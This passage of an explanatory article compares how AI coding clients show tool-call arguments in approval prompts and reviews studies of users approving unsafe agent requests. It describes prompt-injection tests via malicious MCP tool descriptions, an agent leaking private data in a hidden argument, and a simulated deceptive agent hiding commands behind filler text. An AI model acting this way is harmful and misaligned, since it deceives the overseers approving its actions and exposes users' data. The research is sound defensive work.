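Wiz recommends the same three elements to vendors: resolve the link before asking, mark writes that leave the project, and save nothing until the user agrees. The client should then write to the path it displayed rather than follow the link again, because the link may have changed since the client first resolved it.

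The prompt is harder to fix for shell commands. If `config` is a link, a command that copies a file into it contains only the link's name, and the Bash prompt correctly shows the command as written. To show the destination, the client has to work out which parts of the command are paths. Adversa advises vendors to treat file operations in the shell as writes. Adversa also studied GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI, and it is unclear whether their prompts now resolve linked paths.

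Until a client shows the destination, users can check it with `realpath`, a terminal command that resolves links. The researcher in 송's report suggests running it on the path from the prompt and refusing the request if the result is outside the project. For Augment and Windsurf, which had no fix when the flaw was disclosed, The Hacker News advises against opening untrusted projects. Running an agent in a container with limited file access is safer than checking each path, because it also restricts writes that happen without a prompt. Checking `git status` afterwards is not enough, because Git doesn't list changes to files outside the project.

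## What have independent comparisons found?

In November 2025, researchers at the New York Institute of Technology compared seven clients on how well they show a tool call's arguments, and rated Cline highest and Cursor and Langflow lowest. The versions they rated are now a year old, and their description of Cline's prompt doesn't match its rating. Later studies of users suggest that people approve many unsafe requests even when the prompt shows the exact arguments.

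### The seven-client study

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested how the clients handled malicious MCP servers. In each test, a server offered an apparently harmless tool with instructions for the model hidden in its description. The researchers made an ordinary request, such as to add two numbers, and recorded whether the hidden instructions took effect. The four tests covered reading private files, logging the user's tool calls, creating deceptive links and running downloaded scripts.

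The researchers also rated six security features of each client. One was parameter visibility, which they defined as how completely users can view a tool's parameters (its arguments) "before and during execution". They registered tools with different numbers and lengths of parameters, triggered calls and took screenshots of the approval dialogs. They then checked whether users had to scroll and whether the client cut off any values. There were three possible ratings:

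- High: the client displays all parameters and values prominently, in a clear format.
- Partial: some parameters are visible, but users have to scroll, and important information may be hard to see.
- Low: the client hides or cuts off parameters, or users have to scroll a long way.

| Client | Version | Model | Parameter visibility | Attack tests rated Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | High | 3 of 4 |
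| Claude Desktop for Windows | 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | 3 of 4 |
| Claude Code | 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | 3 of 4 |
| Continue | 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | 3 of 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | 3 of 4 |
| Cursor | 1.6.45 | Several, default setting | Low | 0 of 4 |
| Langflow | 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Low | 1 of 4 |

Continue is an open-source coding assistant for VS Code. Langflow is a visual tool for building AI workflows, so its rating is weak evidence about approval prompts in chat assistants or coding agents.

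A related paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), lists the same versions, month, four tests and ratings, so the two papers count as one comparison. Its new material is mostly a catalogue of 57 possible threats to MCP systems and advice on defences.

According to the related paper, the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contained every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read the complete values. This fills part of the gap in Anthropic's documentation of the connector prompt. In version 0.14.4, the prompt would probably have included the sample UPDATE, perhaps with its WHERE clause out of view on the right. The current app may be different.

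### How reliable the ratings are

The sideways scrolling casts doubt on Cline's rating. Under the researchers' criteria, a dialog that requires such scrolling should get Partial, as Claude Desktop did, but Cline got High. Cline may have laid out the values more clearly, but neither paper explains the difference. Both papers also list users' inability to see all parameters before a tool runs as a common weakness. The study is weak evidence that Cline showed more than Claude Desktop.

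Huang and colleagues don't state how many calls they made, whether they repeated them or how many people assigned the ratings. They did the assessment themselves and acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

Another team could follow the procedure but might not reach the same ratings, because the criteria don't specify a window size, the length of the arguments or how much scrolling counts as extensive. They also don't make clear how to rate a collapsed view that opens with one click. Cursor's documentation described such a view in September 2025, so Cursor's Low rating could mean that the arguments were behind an arrow or missing. The researchers put logs and screenshots on GitHub, which could settle some of these points. The first paper describes this record as complete, while the second describes it as covering representative tests.

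Parameter visibility mostly measures what the client displays, although "during execution" could include text that appears after approval. The attack results depend much more on the model. The file-reading attack failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to carry it out. Such a refusal doesn't test the approval prompt, because the model never makes the call that would need approval.

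Cursor and Langflow may look less safe in the table because of the models they ran, rather than because they hid arguments. Langflow ran an older Claude model and Cursor a mix of models, so the tests can't separate the client's effect from the model's. According to the related paper, every client except Gemini CLI used the same model, and the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The paper's list of models contradicts the first claim, which leaves little support for the second.

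One attack result does concern the display. In the file-reading test, Cursor passed private data to the tool in a hidden argument. According to the first paper's text, the user approved the access, but according to its results table, the user saw only a request to add two numbers. Both can be true if the approval prompt left out the hidden argument.

The researchers tested a version of Cursor that was already old, since some users had version 2.0.18 by October 2025. The rating also predates the missing arguments of summer 2026, so it can't confirm that fault. The study did not test ChatGPT, Codex or Copilot, though the researchers expected Copilot to resemble Cline and Continue.

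### Other comparisons of clients

The related paper lists two earlier tests, one of Claude Desktop, Cursor and ChatGPT, and the other of Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. As Huang and colleagues describe them, both examined attacks rather than what the prompts displayed.

In a more recent comparison, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes in late May and early June 2026. They studied how users set permissions and how the products enforce them, so their results don't update the visibility ratings. They found that most products relied on frequent approval prompts, and that the alternative was often an automated reviewer that users couldn't inspect or control. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permission rules for the browser.

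They also found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode. By late August, OpenAI's help page listed settings that allowed this. Either ChatGPT changed during the summer or the researchers' accounts lacked those settings, so their finding is no longer reliable.

### Do users approve the agent's own summary?

In *What You Approve Is What Executes* (June 2026), Weng makes a much stronger claim about coding agents, that "the human approves a summary the agent writes", and names Claude Code, Cline and Codex CLI as examples. If this were true of approval prompts in general, reading them carefully would not protect users from a misled agent.

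The claim is too broad, because several agents let users check the call itself in the approval prompt. Claude Code displays the command below the description, Codex shows it after a dollar sign, and Copilot in VS Code shows the exact terminal command. Cline's approval dialog contained the arguments in November 2025, even if users had to scroll to see them.

Weng did not test any commercial agent. The claim rests on Checkmarx's report about misleading approval dialogs, and the experiments use a program that imitates a deceptive agent. The baseline, which Weng calls "intentionally weak", is a simulated approver who sees only the agent's description. Some of the paper's attacks, such as pushing the command out of view with filler text, make sense only if the approval prompt shows the command.

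A user who reads only the description above a Bash command in Claude Code is almost certainly relying on the agent's summary. In some Cursor and Codex prompts, users saw only an automatic reviewer's explanation, so they couldn't compare it with the call.

### Do people notice a wrong argument?

None of the user studies below measured how many people noticed a wrong argument in a real client's approval prompt. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) came closest in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which used mock prompts. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them equally among four versions of an approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in tasks that involved email, shared documents or purchasing.

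| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
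| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

People approved unsafe requests 11.7 percentage points less often when they could see the exact arguments, but they still approved more than four in ten. The paper gives no margin of error for this comparison. A simple calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range from about a 1-point increase to a 24-point reduction. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made several of the decisions. Showing the arguments may well help, but this study is too small to prove it.

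About two-thirds of the unsafe requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps, so the arguments alone couldn't have exposed them. For example, an agent might send an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted to keep private. In the other third, the problem was in the call itself, such as a forbidden recipient. People who had the arguments, the original instructions and the log approved requests of this second kind in 10 of 40 decisions. That is the nearest available figure for how often people miss a wrong argument, though the sample is small.

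A missing WHERE condition may be harder to catch than a forbidden recipient, because the user has to read SQL and notice the omission. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than a developer who approves routine calls all day. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit could become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare.

People can also approve an unwanted action when the prompt describes it in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and mostly chose to decide each case when it came up. Participants in that group personally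 approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Another group, which had to approve each action individually, blocked about 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), even though it saw more prompts. So more prompts don't always mean less care, at least over 18 actions. The study didn't test whether people understand raw arguments, because its prompts didn't contain any. Some participants may also have approved actions they recognized as excessive because the actions seemed useful.

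There is less evidence about professional developers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said that how closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. These are self-reports, so they don't show what participants notice. The researchers say no earlier study had looked at how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests from coding agents.

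A laboratory study suggests that such accounts may be too optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, even though they felt confident. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, some said they approved commands without examining them.

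Participants in the laboratory study reviewed finished code, so the results may not carry over to approval prompts. Still, an UPDATE without its WHERE clause runs without an error, like the defects participants missed.
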